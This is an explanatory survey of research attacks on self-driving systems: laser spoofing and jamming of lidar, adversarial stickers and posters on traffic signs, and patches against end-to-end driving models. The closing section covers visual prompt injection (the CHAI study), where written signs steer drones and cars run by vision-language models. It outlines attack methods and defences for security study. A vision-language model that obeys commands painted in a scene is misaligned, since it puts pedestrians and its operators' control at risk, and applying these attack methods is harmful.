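Here c is the speed of light, and dividing by two accounts for the pulse's round trip. An echo from an object 10 metres away returns after about 67 nanoseconds. A timing error of 1 nanosecond changes the measured range by 15 centimetres. The sensor combines each range with the direction of the pulse to get one point of the point cloud.

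### How false echoes add or hide an object

An attacker with a laser of the right wavelength can send a false echo to the sensor. If the false echo is stronger than the real one, the sensor uses its arrival time to compute the range. The attacker can only move each false point nearer or further along its beam, because the direction depends on where the lidar was pointing when it fired. To make a nonexistent car appear, the attacker has to place many points at the right ranges over a wide enough angle.

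Suppose an attacker 30 metres away wants a false car to appear 5 metres in front of the victim. The false echo must arrive 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, but the lidar's pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to reach the attacker. An attacker who waits for each pulse before responding can therefore create points only at 30 metres or beyond. To place them nearer, the attacker must predict when the next pulse will leave. Older lidars fire on a fixed schedule, so the attacker can do this after detecting a few pulses.

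False echoes can also hide a real object. Many lidars report only the strongest echo of each pulse, and driving software usually deletes points very close to the sensor because they are unreliable. If an attacker creates a strong false echo at very short range, the lidar reports it instead of the real one, and the software then deletes the false point. Another method, which requires no prediction, is to flood the sensor with so many pulses that nearly every measurement picks up a false one, scattering the object's points randomly along their beams.

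### Early attacks on an older sensor

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to create a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of a car. They fired a laser at a stationary VLP-16, a spinning lidar made by Velodyne, and tested the resulting patterns on the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The false points covered only 8 degrees of the horizontal view. Simple patterns, such as a wall, produced no obstacle.

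The team then treated the point positions as an adversarial example and used white-box access to the detector to search for positions that would fool it. Ordinary optimisation kept getting stuck in poor solutions and succeeded in 30 per cent of cases. Combining it with sampling across many positions raised the rate to about 75 per cent. These rates measure only whether the attack fooled the detector. The team tested the effects on driving in Apollo's simulator, where one false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and another kept a car from leaving a traffic light.

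Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, asked why 60 false points had been enough to fool Apollo when a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. They found that the explanation was occlusion. Detectors learn to recognise cars that return few points because other cars partly hide them, but they had not learned that an unobstructed car a few metres ahead cannot return so few.

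Sun and colleagues took the sparse point patterns of hidden cars and placed them 5 to 8 metres in front of the victim. With 60 points and no knowledge of the models, they fooled three types of detector more than 80 per cent of the time. By contrast, 20 patterns they optimised against Apollo with the 2019 method all failed on the other two detectors. They measured the laser's capabilities on a real VLP-16, but calculated the success rate by adding points to about 15,000 recorded scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset.

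*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes a physical removal attack, which hid objects by placing false echoes very close to the sensor. With a VLP-16, Apollo deletes points nearer than 90 centimetres. The attack covered 45 degrees of the sensor's view. At a distance d, this hides a strip 2d · sin(22.5°) wide, or about 7.7 metres at 10 metres.

Most of the physical tests used a stationary sensor, but the team also tracked a car moving at 5 km/h. They removed 90 per cent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent. The reported collisions, with a pedestrian at a crossing and with a stopped vehicle, happened in a simulator that assumed ideal attack conditions.

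### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Manufacturers of newer lidars vary the pulses to keep nearby units from interfering with each other, which also makes attacks harder. Random timing changes the interval between pulses unpredictably, so an attacker can't place a point at a chosen range. With a pulse fingerprint, the lidar sends, for example, two pulses with a varying gap and rejects echoes with the wrong gap.

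Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, 2023) studied nine lidars, six of them newer models, with the sensors stationary and the laser at most 10 metres away. Better optics let them inject more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16 scan, across more than 80 degrees. This was enough to form the shape of a complete car, and they no longer needed to exploit a weakness in the object detector. Typical errors were 10 centimetres for a point within a scan and 35 centimetres for the whole pattern between scans, or timing errors of 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds.

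But they could inject a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16. Random pulse timing or pulse fingerprints prevented this on the newer lidars. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so its false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance.

To estimate the effect on detectors, the researchers applied the measured errors to a false car in recorded data. With fixed timing, the car fooled five detectors trained on KITTI in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. Random timing cut this to between 16 and 34 per cent, averaged over the timing patterns of five lidars. The real benefit of random timing may be smaller, because the errors used in the tests seem too large. One lidar's intervals varied with a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds, which the ranging formula converts to 0.75 metres, but the tests used 1.5 metres. The other lidars' figures also seem to be doubled.

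The detector's training data also made a large difference. The table shows how often the false car fooled versions of one detector design, PointPillars, trained on different datasets.

| Training data | Fixed timing | Random timing (average) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The detectors trained on Lyft and nuScenes data can recognise a car from as few as 10 points, so they still detect a false car when its points are badly scattered. The same sensitivity makes it harder to hide a real car from them. The Waymo and Apollo versions resist false cars better, but real cars are easier to hide from them. Tuning a detector against one attack may therefore make the other easier.

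Random timing is less useful against flooding, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues developed into a practical removal attack. Outdoors, the attack hid five parked cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 scans over more than ten seconds. The team also simulated a car approaching a stopped sedan at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 metres or more from the sedan, the car crashed in all ten runs, with both older lidars and a newer one that uses random timing.

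With the XT32, a lidar that uses fingerprints, the simulated car never crashed. The attack still hid the sedan from the detector in up to 32 per cent of cases, but probably not consistently enough to fool the software that tracks objects over time. Fingerprints lowered the success rate of attacks that add false cars by only 3 per cent on average, because about 100 false points passed the check by chance, which was enough to fool most detectors.

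More complex fingerprints would need more pulses, and eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If a lidar splits its power among N pulses, its range falls by a factor of roughly √N. With four pulses per measurement, for example, a 200-metre range would fall to about 100 metres.

### Tests at 60 km/h

Hitting a small sensor on a moving car is much harder than hitting one on a bench. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes earlier work in which attacker and victim drove at similar speeds, so the laser hardly had to turn. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar by its infrared light and turns to follow it (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). The parts cost about $2,300, and the team used another $11,400 worth of laboratory equipment and a laptop.

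A human driver drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards the device at up to 60 km/h on a straight, flat private road. A pedestrian stood beside the lane. Against a newer lidar with random timing, flooding hid the pedestrian from the detector at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the driver's reaction time.

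The team also found a way to bypass fingerprints. If an attacker fires enough pulses, some will match the right gap by chance, but firing so fast overheats the laser. Their adaptive attack fires rapidly only while the lidar is scanning the target, so the laser can cool in between. On stationary lidars it removed at least 96 per cent of the points in the target area, including on the XT32, which had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study. It also hid a real car 12 metres away for 15 seconds, with a 98 per cent success rate.

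The results for the adaptive attack at 60 km/h are less clear. The table compares how often the detector missed the pedestrian with and without the attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |

The attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack, so the 50 per cent success rate at that range is not evidence of an effect. The researchers blame the drop in success rate mainly on their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses.

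They also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that used an older lidar and Autoware, another open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, it crashed into an inflatable car; without the attack, it had stopped 7 metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The high-speed results come from a car with a human driver, and the only physical crash happened at walking pace. The lidars in Waymo's robotaxis are not on sale, so neither study by Sato's group tested them.

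Researchers still disagree about how practical these attacks are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malware hidden inside a lidar, describes laser spoofing from outside as hard to sustain against moving vehicles. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates false and missing objects over time, treats attacks from the roadside as practical. The road tests support *ATLAS* for attacks that remove obstacles. Adding false objects is still difficult on newer lidars, mainly because the attacker cannot predict the pulses.

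### Checks on occlusion and laser physics

Software can also check whether a point cloud is physically possible. A real car blocks most of the lidar's beams, while most beams pass through a false car made of 60 points and reach the road beyond. Sun and colleagues built this test into a program called CARLO, which checks the empty space inside each detected box and the points in front of and behind it. CARLO cut the success rate of their attack from about 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. A redesigned detector that makes more use of the view from the sensor cut it to 2.3 per cent.

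Both defences assume that an attacker cannot inject enough points to draw a solid car. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this on the VLP-16, though they could not do it on newer lidars. CARLO also fails against removal attacks, because they leave no false object to examine.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed two checks for missing objects. The first, which looks for false shadows in the point cloud, caught 91.2 per cent of attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5 per cent of normal cases. If each case is one scan, a lidar that scans ten times a second would produce almost two false alarms per second. The second, which uses the horizontal angles of the points, caught every attack and had a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per cent, or about one false alarm every eight minutes on the same assumptions.

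Flooding produces random noise that rarely occurs in normal scans, so software should be able to detect it. Recovering the scene is harder because, as *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains, the noisy points contain almost no information about the original objects. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform, the record of returning light that a lidar normally reduces to points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a car could at least slow down when it detects the noise. This would reduce the danger of a crash, but an attacker could still use the noise to hold up traffic.

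A mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses, so the echo has the correct timing and fingerprint, and neither sensor defence would reject it. *MirrorGuard* (2026) instead uses software to remove the false points that the mirror creates.

Many robots also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to earlier scans or a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this kind of positioning while a robot travels a long distance. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues extended such attacks to city streets and indoor spaces, where earlier attempts had often failed because there were so many landmarks. Their defence compares the lidar's estimate of movement with the inertial unit's, much like the inertial check for false satellite positions.

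### From a false point to a crash

A false object affects road safety only if it changes what the car does. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew error propagation graphs to trace each attack through the car's software. The nodes are attacks, errors in the software, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow is labeled with the conditions under which one node leads to the next.

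How far many errors propagate depends on the attack's precision and continuity. Precision is how accurately the attacker can cause a particular error, and continuity is how reliably they can sustain it from one frame to the next. The survey normally rates continuity as medium at best if the attack succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames.

In one of the survey's examples, an attacker creates a false car to make the victim brake. A false car directly in front would trigger hard braking at once, but creating one within 5 metres is difficult against newer lidars and robust detectors. A moving false car further away may work better. If it drifts sideways by 10 centimetres per scan, at ten scans per second, the tracker calculates a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. A three-second forecast then places it 3 metres further sideways, possibly in the victim's path, and the planner brakes to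 avoid the predicted collision. The attacker must keep the false car moving consistently over many scans.

Tracking and prediction can also filter out errors. A tracker keeps an object in memory through an occasional missed detection, so a removal attack has to succeed in scan after scan. Apollo smooths the paths of objects before forecasting them and may not forecast a path for an object that is barely moving. An attack that relies on small errors in the position of a parked car would therefore probably fail in Apollo, even if it fools the prediction model in tests of that model alone.

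In other cases, these modules make an error worse. Using recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and its history and started a new track, which was too short for the prediction module to make a forecast for the car. The researchers changed the label in software, so the test shows a weakness in tracking but does not show that a laser could exploit it.

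The graphs show which routes are possible, but not how likely each one is. Fifteen specialists checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. They rated the graphs highly for correctness, but only 53 per cent approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty.

### Sensor fusion under attack

Most published success rates are for attacks on systems that use one type of sensor. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider fusion a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, since a camera may still detect a pedestrian that a laser has hidden from the lidar.

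How much fusion helps depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. If it accepts an object only when both camera and lidar detect it, a false car in the lidar data has no effect, but hiding a real car from the lidar is enough to make the software miss it. If it accepts any object that either sensor detects, hiding the car from the lidar fails, but the software accepts the false car. Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but they have the same trade-off.

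Some attacks exploit this weighting. The survey describes one by Hallyburton and colleagues that changes only the lidar data, in a region chosen so that the lidar dominates the fused result. Another uses a physical object designed to fool both the camera and the lidar. When Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested their removal attack on three models that combine camera and lidar, detection rates fell by 43 to 76 per cent. Autoware's fusion failed when the attack removed all the target's points, even though the attack did not affect the camera.

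Fusion also depends on combining sensor data from the same moment. In a test on recorded data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second, and a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They report that some attacks designed to slow perception have caused delays of more than eight seconds.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think sensor fusion is far from a sufficient defence, because today's driverless cars rely heavily on lidar. Their crash test is weak evidence for this, since they describe only a lidar detector on the vehicle and no camera or radar that might have caught the error. They also doubt that extra lidars would help much, because an attacker could aim a separate device at each one. Engineers also tend to point lidars at different areas to keep them from interfering with each other, so the attacker may need to blind only one to hide a pedestrian.

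## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

Attacks that alter traffic signs target a car's learned models and leave its sensors working normally. In 2017, researchers showed that stickers could make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In later tests on commercial cars, such attacks have ranged from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

### Early attacks on research models

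Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made a classifier they had built give the sign a wrong label of their choosing in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs.

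A car needs a detector, which has to find a sign in the whole scene before labeling it, whereas a classifier labels an image that already shows little except the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered signs of this kind did not fool two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It argued that to fool a detector, a pattern would have to work despite changes of view and imprecision in where the detector places its box around the sign.

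The Eykholt team then designed patterns specifically for detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO v2 divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so hiding a stop sign requires keeping the stop-sign score low in all 1,805 boxes. The team searched for a pattern that lowered the highest of these scores. Outdoors, the detector missed the sign in 72.5 per cent of frames when a poster covered it and in 63.5 per cent when it carried stickers. In preliminary tests, other stickers made the detector report stop signs that did not exist. The attacks worked at distances of up to 30 feet (about 9 metres). The team left tests on real autonomous vehicles to future work.

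### How a pattern is optimised and transferred

The search for a printable pattern uses the averaging over views described in the first section, with extra terms for the sign and the printer. In the 2017 paper, the attacker looks for the pattern d that minimises

λ‖M·d‖ + N(M·d) + the average over views i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y*)

M is a mask that confines the pattern to the places where the stickers will go. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets how strongly it does so. N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign at a different distance, from a different angle or in different light, Tᵢ distorts the pattern to match that view, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. A pattern that works from only one angle has a high average loss, so the search discards it. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs as well as simulated changes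 because simulation can miss physical effects.

Carmakers don't publish their models, so attackers often optimise the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the car. This can work because models that learn the same task from similar images often rely on similar features, but it is unreliable. The 2018 poster, optimised for YOLO v2, fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9 per cent of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2 per cent outdoors.

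Some patterns rarely work on detectors other than the one they were designed with. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) introduced patterns that make detectors miss objects or report ones that aren't there, including stop signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 simulated scenes to test one that makes detectors report a nonexistent stop sign. It succeeded in 98.6 per cent of the scenes on YOLO v3, the detector its designers had used, but in only about 5 per cent on average on seven others.

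In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman attacked a production car without access to its sign-recognition software. They used their own classifiers to design about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, then showed them on a television to a camera connected to a different classifier. About 100 signs fooled that classifier from more than 90 per cent of the viewing positions where it had read the unaltered sign correctly. The team chose some of these signs by hand, printed them at full size and drove the car past them on a test track in the Negev desert.

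Around 40 per cent of the printed signs worked, and did so on almost every lap. The team counted an attack as successful if the car displayed the wrong speed limit or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. The 40 per cent applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection. The researchers had expected fewer than 5 per cent of their patterns to transfer. Still, the test showed that an attacker could fool at least one commercial system without knowing how it worked.

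### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested four commercial car models to find out how common the weakness is. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They applied three attacks from earlier research, including the one from *Seeing isn't Believing*, to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

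Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers. Both affected the stop-sign function of the same car and worked in every run, which is a serious problem for that car's owner even though the attacks failed on the other cars.

Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But chance could not plausibly explain 28 failures, so the low overall rate is convincing. The comparison with 51.6 per cent is less exact. *Seeing isn't Believing*, for instance, measured the share of video frames in which a detector made a mistake, whereas the commercial tests recorded whether the attack fooled the car's whole recognition system.

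### Why hiding a sign is harder than inventing one

Wang and colleagues think a major reason for the low success rate is a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps that sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location. This is useful in ordinary driving, when a lorry or glare may briefly block the camera's view. Three of the four cars had this kind of memory. The fourth did not, but it resisted every attack, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. Poor transfer to unfamiliar models probably accounts for some of the failures.

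Suppose the car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack fools it with probability p each time. To hide a real sign, the attacker must succeed every time, because the car will remember a single correct detection. To invent a sign, the attacker needs to succeed only once:

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, and the chance of inventing one is about 97 per cent. The table extends the calculation to n = 20, which is one second of driving for a system that processes 20 images a second.

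| Success rate per image | Hiding, 5 images | Hiding, 20 images | Inventing, 5 images | Inventing, 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | under 0.001% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 3% | under 0.001% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, the stickers that hid a sign in 63.5 per cent of outdoor frames would hide it from a car that remembers detected signs in only about one of every 9,000 one-second approaches. As with false lidar points, later stages of the software can also prevent a detector's mistakes from affecting how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70 per cent misdetection could have no effect on a complete driving system.

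The formula underestimates the chance of hiding a sign because it treats consecutive images as independent. Two images taken 50 milliseconds apart show almost the same view in the same light, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. In the extreme case, where the attack works on either all the images or none, hiding and inventing a sign both have probability p, however many images the car takes.

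Wang and colleagues found that the success rate also changes with distance, so using an average for p can be misleading. If a hiding attack has a 99 per cent chance of success at four distances and a 10 per cent chance at a fifth, its average is 81 per cent. Using that average in the formula gives a 35 per cent chance of hiding the sign throughout. Multiplying the five probabilities gives less than 10 per cent, because the car has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the sign at the fifth distance.

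Engineers can change how many detections the car requires before it accepts a sign. With p = 0.5 and n = 5, requiring two instead of one lowers the chance of inventing a sign from 97 to 81 per cent but raises the chance of hiding one from 3 to 19 per cent. Software that combines camera and lidar involves the same kind of trade-off.

### Invented signs on two commercial cars

DiffSign, an attack by Ma and colleagues, exploits this asymmetry. It uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to make posters that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people see as artwork. The search changes the whole picture instead of adjusting individual pixels, and the resulting posters transfer better to other detectors. In sunlight and viewed straight on, a poster optimised for YOLO v5 made six other detectors report a stop sign in 64 to 100 per cent of frames.

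The team then drove two cars from unnamed leading brands past posters that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign. They put the posters in front of the car or off to one side and made ten runs in each arrangement. Following the advice in the earlier commercial tests, they drove the car away between runs to clear the last sign from its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 per cent of runs.

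This is far above the 6.67 per cent in the earlier tests, but memory may not be the only cause, because the two studies used different cars, signs and patterns. The posters' better transfer probably also helped. The team tested on a sunny afternoon. In their other experiments, the false stop sign fooled the detector in only 47.8 per cent of frames at night. They argue that a car with memory would still accept the sign nearly every time, which fits the formula, but they did not test this on a commercial car.

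A car may display a false speed limit on its dashboard without braking for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing*, because it detected that pattern too late to react. To affect driving, a false sign has to be detected from far enough away for the car to react, even if the car stores the sign after a single detection.

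The posters are also more conspicuous than the headline result suggests. Among 121 people, 21 per cent thought the false stop sign was real, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. But only 41 per cent thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

### Adversarial training and input filters

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own model while it is learning and train it to give the correct answer anyway. They look for model parameters θ that solve

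minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed changes d of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

The inner step finds the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer step adjusts the model to resist it. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as normal. Morgulis and colleagues describe a version that needs less computation because it makes each attack with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The model usually also loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

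Adversarial training provides no guarantee, because the search during training may miss the worst change and a real attacker may use a kind of change the engineers didn't allow for. A model trained against faint changes across the whole image may still be vulnerable to stickers. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) instead redesigns the signs themselves to make them harder to confuse. It reports accuracy against the strongest of several sticker attacks, which is a better test than using only the attack the defence was designed to stop.

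Filters are meant to remove or weaken the pattern before the image reaches the model. They are easy to add because the model needs no retraining. Some apply ordinary image processing, such as blurring or JPEG compression. Others detect a suspicious patch and blank it out, as in the PatchZero method that *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reviews. Neither kind guarantees a correct prediction on the filtered image.

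Ma and colleagues tested both kinds against their posters. Most of the image-processing filters blocked some attacks at high strength, but successful attacks still occurred, and the team judged the filters impractical for real cars. The methods that look for patches had a severe trade-off:

- **NAPGuard** kept 97 per cent of genuine sign detections, but the attack still succeeded in 83 per cent of cases.
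- **NutNet** cut the attack success rate to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of genuine signs.

Against a third method, SAC, the attack still succeeded 58 per cent of the time. These tools detect features that distinguish artificial patterns from ordinary scenes, but the posters look too much like ordinary pictures. NutNet would be useless in a car because it removes nearly all stop signs.

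### Certified robustness

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output on a given image, but the proof does not cover attacks beyond that limit.

In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the leading answer with probability p_A, which is above one half. Then no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

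R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.99, then R = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

This limit covers very faint changes spread over the whole image, but not stickers. Turning one pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, for a total change of √3, or about 1.73. That is already more than three times the limit, and a sticker may cover hundreds of pixels. Engineers can raise R by adding more noise, but this makes signs harder for the model to recognise. Estimating p_A reliably can also take thousands of copies of each image, which is difficult for a car that has to process 20 images a second.

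Patch certification is better suited to stickers because it covers any change to the pixels within one area, up to a set size. One method, PatchCleanser, masks different parts of the image so that any patch of the allowed size is hidden by at least one mask. If the model gives the right answer on the clean image under every possible pair of masks, this proves that no such patch can change its final answer. With 36 mask positions, this means checking 630 pairs. In normal use, the car would need at least 36 predictions for each image instead of one.

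The masks also cover useful parts of the picture. If a mask hides the first digit of a speed limit, the model may be unable to tell 25 from 35, so the method cannot certify that image. A poster covering the whole sign exceeds any reasonable limit on patch size, and a guarantee against one patch doesn't cover the two separate stickers that Eykholt and colleagues used in 2018.

Researchers normally calculate these certificates on clean test images with known correct answers. On the road, the correct answer is unknown and the image may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) works towards certifying images after deployment, including those that already contain a patch.

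### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that a car uses a filter F can include it in the search, along with the changes of view t:

maximise the average over t of L(f(F(t(x + d))), y)

The search then favours patterns that survive the filter. A defence that performs well against old patterns may fail against these new ones, so researchers need to test it against an attacker who knows how it works. Morgulis and colleagues report that an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke every defence published up to then. Ma and colleagues did not redesign their posters to beat each filter, so an informed attacker might do even better than their posters did.

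*AD²* (2026), a detector for attacks on end-to-end driving systems, was also tested only against attackers who did not know about it. This gap in the evidence is less of a problem for certified defences because their proofs cover every attack within a set limit, including those by attackers who know about the defence. However, such attackers will choose an attack outside the limit.

### Models that turn camera images into driving actions

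An attacker can directly target the path that an end-to-end model plans for a car. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on such models, using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. The patches raised one model's rate of unsafe time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent.

The paper's attack success rates are harder to interpret than the changes in unsafe driving, and they are much weaker evidence. Across all the recorded drives, random patterns "succeeded" in 45 per cent of cases on one model and 55 per cent on another, but barely changed the average driving score. A success rate of 50 per cent could therefore mean that a poster has no harmful effect.

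In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to lead a car to a different destination without making it crash. The attacker drives in front with a screen on the back of their vehicle, watches how the victim's car responds, and changes the pattern to steer it. Because the attacker can correct a failed attempt with a new pattern, this partly avoids the difficulty of hiding a printed sign. The patterns contain no commands for the model to read, unlike the written instructions covered in the next section.

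In simulation, the attack brought the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The team tested the attack on two research driving models and a small-scale physical car. These systems relied mainly on a camera. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker knew the model's parameters or had a similar model. The attacker must also stay in front of the victim for much of the journey. A car that compared its GPS position with the planned route should be able to detect the diversion, unless the attacker also spoofed its GPS.

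*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) came closer to a commercial system by testing openpilot, driver-assistance software that people use in their own cars, in a driving simulator. With no added safety mechanisms, the patches caused an accident in every run. The experiments also included automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and a simulated driver, because on the road any of these might prevent a crash after the model makes a mistake.

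## Written commands that misdirect drones and cars run by vision-language models

The altered signs in the previous section fooled models that label objects. Some newer drones, robots and cars use a vision-language model to decide what to do, and an attacker can try to change that decision with a written sentence. This attack is called visual prompt injection. The text can be ordinary words that any passer-by could read.

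### How words in a scene reach the planner

A vision-language model divides each camera image into small patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. The model also turns the words of its instruction into tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens and the instruction together, as *FoveaVLA* (2026) explains for robot controllers of this kind. When used as a planner, the model answers in text, such as "brake", and a conventional controller carries out the answer. In DriveLM, a research driving system, the model receives images from six cameras and answers a series of questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, before choosing the car's action.

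The model turns an image patch that shows painted letters into a token in the same way as a patch that shows a pedestrian. Because the model has learned to read, the tokens can carry the meaning of the words, but they don't indicate who wrote them or whether that person has any authority over the machine. Training may teach the model to prefer its operator's instruction, but nothing in the design enforces this.

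A written command can change the model's decision while leaving its description of the scene correct, unlike a pattern that makes the model misclassify what is in front of it.

Words can also cause misclassification without giving a command. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed stickers bearing an object's name around the home of a simulated household robot. The robot used CLIP, a model that matches images to phrases by cosine similarity, much as face recognition compares templates. The stickers made it mistake other objects for the one it was looking for in 67.8 per cent of 59 episodes. The wrong label stayed in the robot's map after the sticker was out of view. The researchers had added CLIP to the robot because its original detector did not respond to text.

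### CHAI

In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested written commands on drones and cars. In this black-box attack, the attacker can put up a sign or hold up a display but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its network.

However, the attacker does know the system prompt, the designer's standing instructions to the model. The team argues that product documents and leaks often reveal these instructions. Knowing them matters most when a drone is searching for a particular vehicle, because the attacker can write a sign that matches the description. But this knowledge may not be essential, since *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the model's text inputs or the user's request.

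The attacker chooses the wording w and the appearance a of the sign together, to

maximise over w and a the number of images xᵢ for which f(p, xᵢ with the sign) = y*

Here f is the model, p is its prompt and y* is the answer the attacker wants. A second language model first proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. The search then tries combinations of phrase and colour, and focuses each new round on ones similar to the best so far. Using many images favours signs that also work from views the attacker has not tested.

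The team attacked GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, in three tasks:

- **Drone landing:** the drone must choose an empty roof over a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** a car running DriveLM should take the safe action, such as braking for pedestrians, and the sign tells it to do something else.
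- **Aerial tracking:** a drone running a system called CloudTrack looks for a police car, and the attacker marks an ordinary car to match.

The best per-image success rates in the paper's introduction are 95.5 per cent for tracking, 81.8 for driving and 72.8 for landing. The tracking figure seems slightly too high, because the detailed results give 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 92.5 for InternVL. The table shows the results on images the attacker had not used in the search, and how often the model gave the attacker's answer when there was no sign.

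| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

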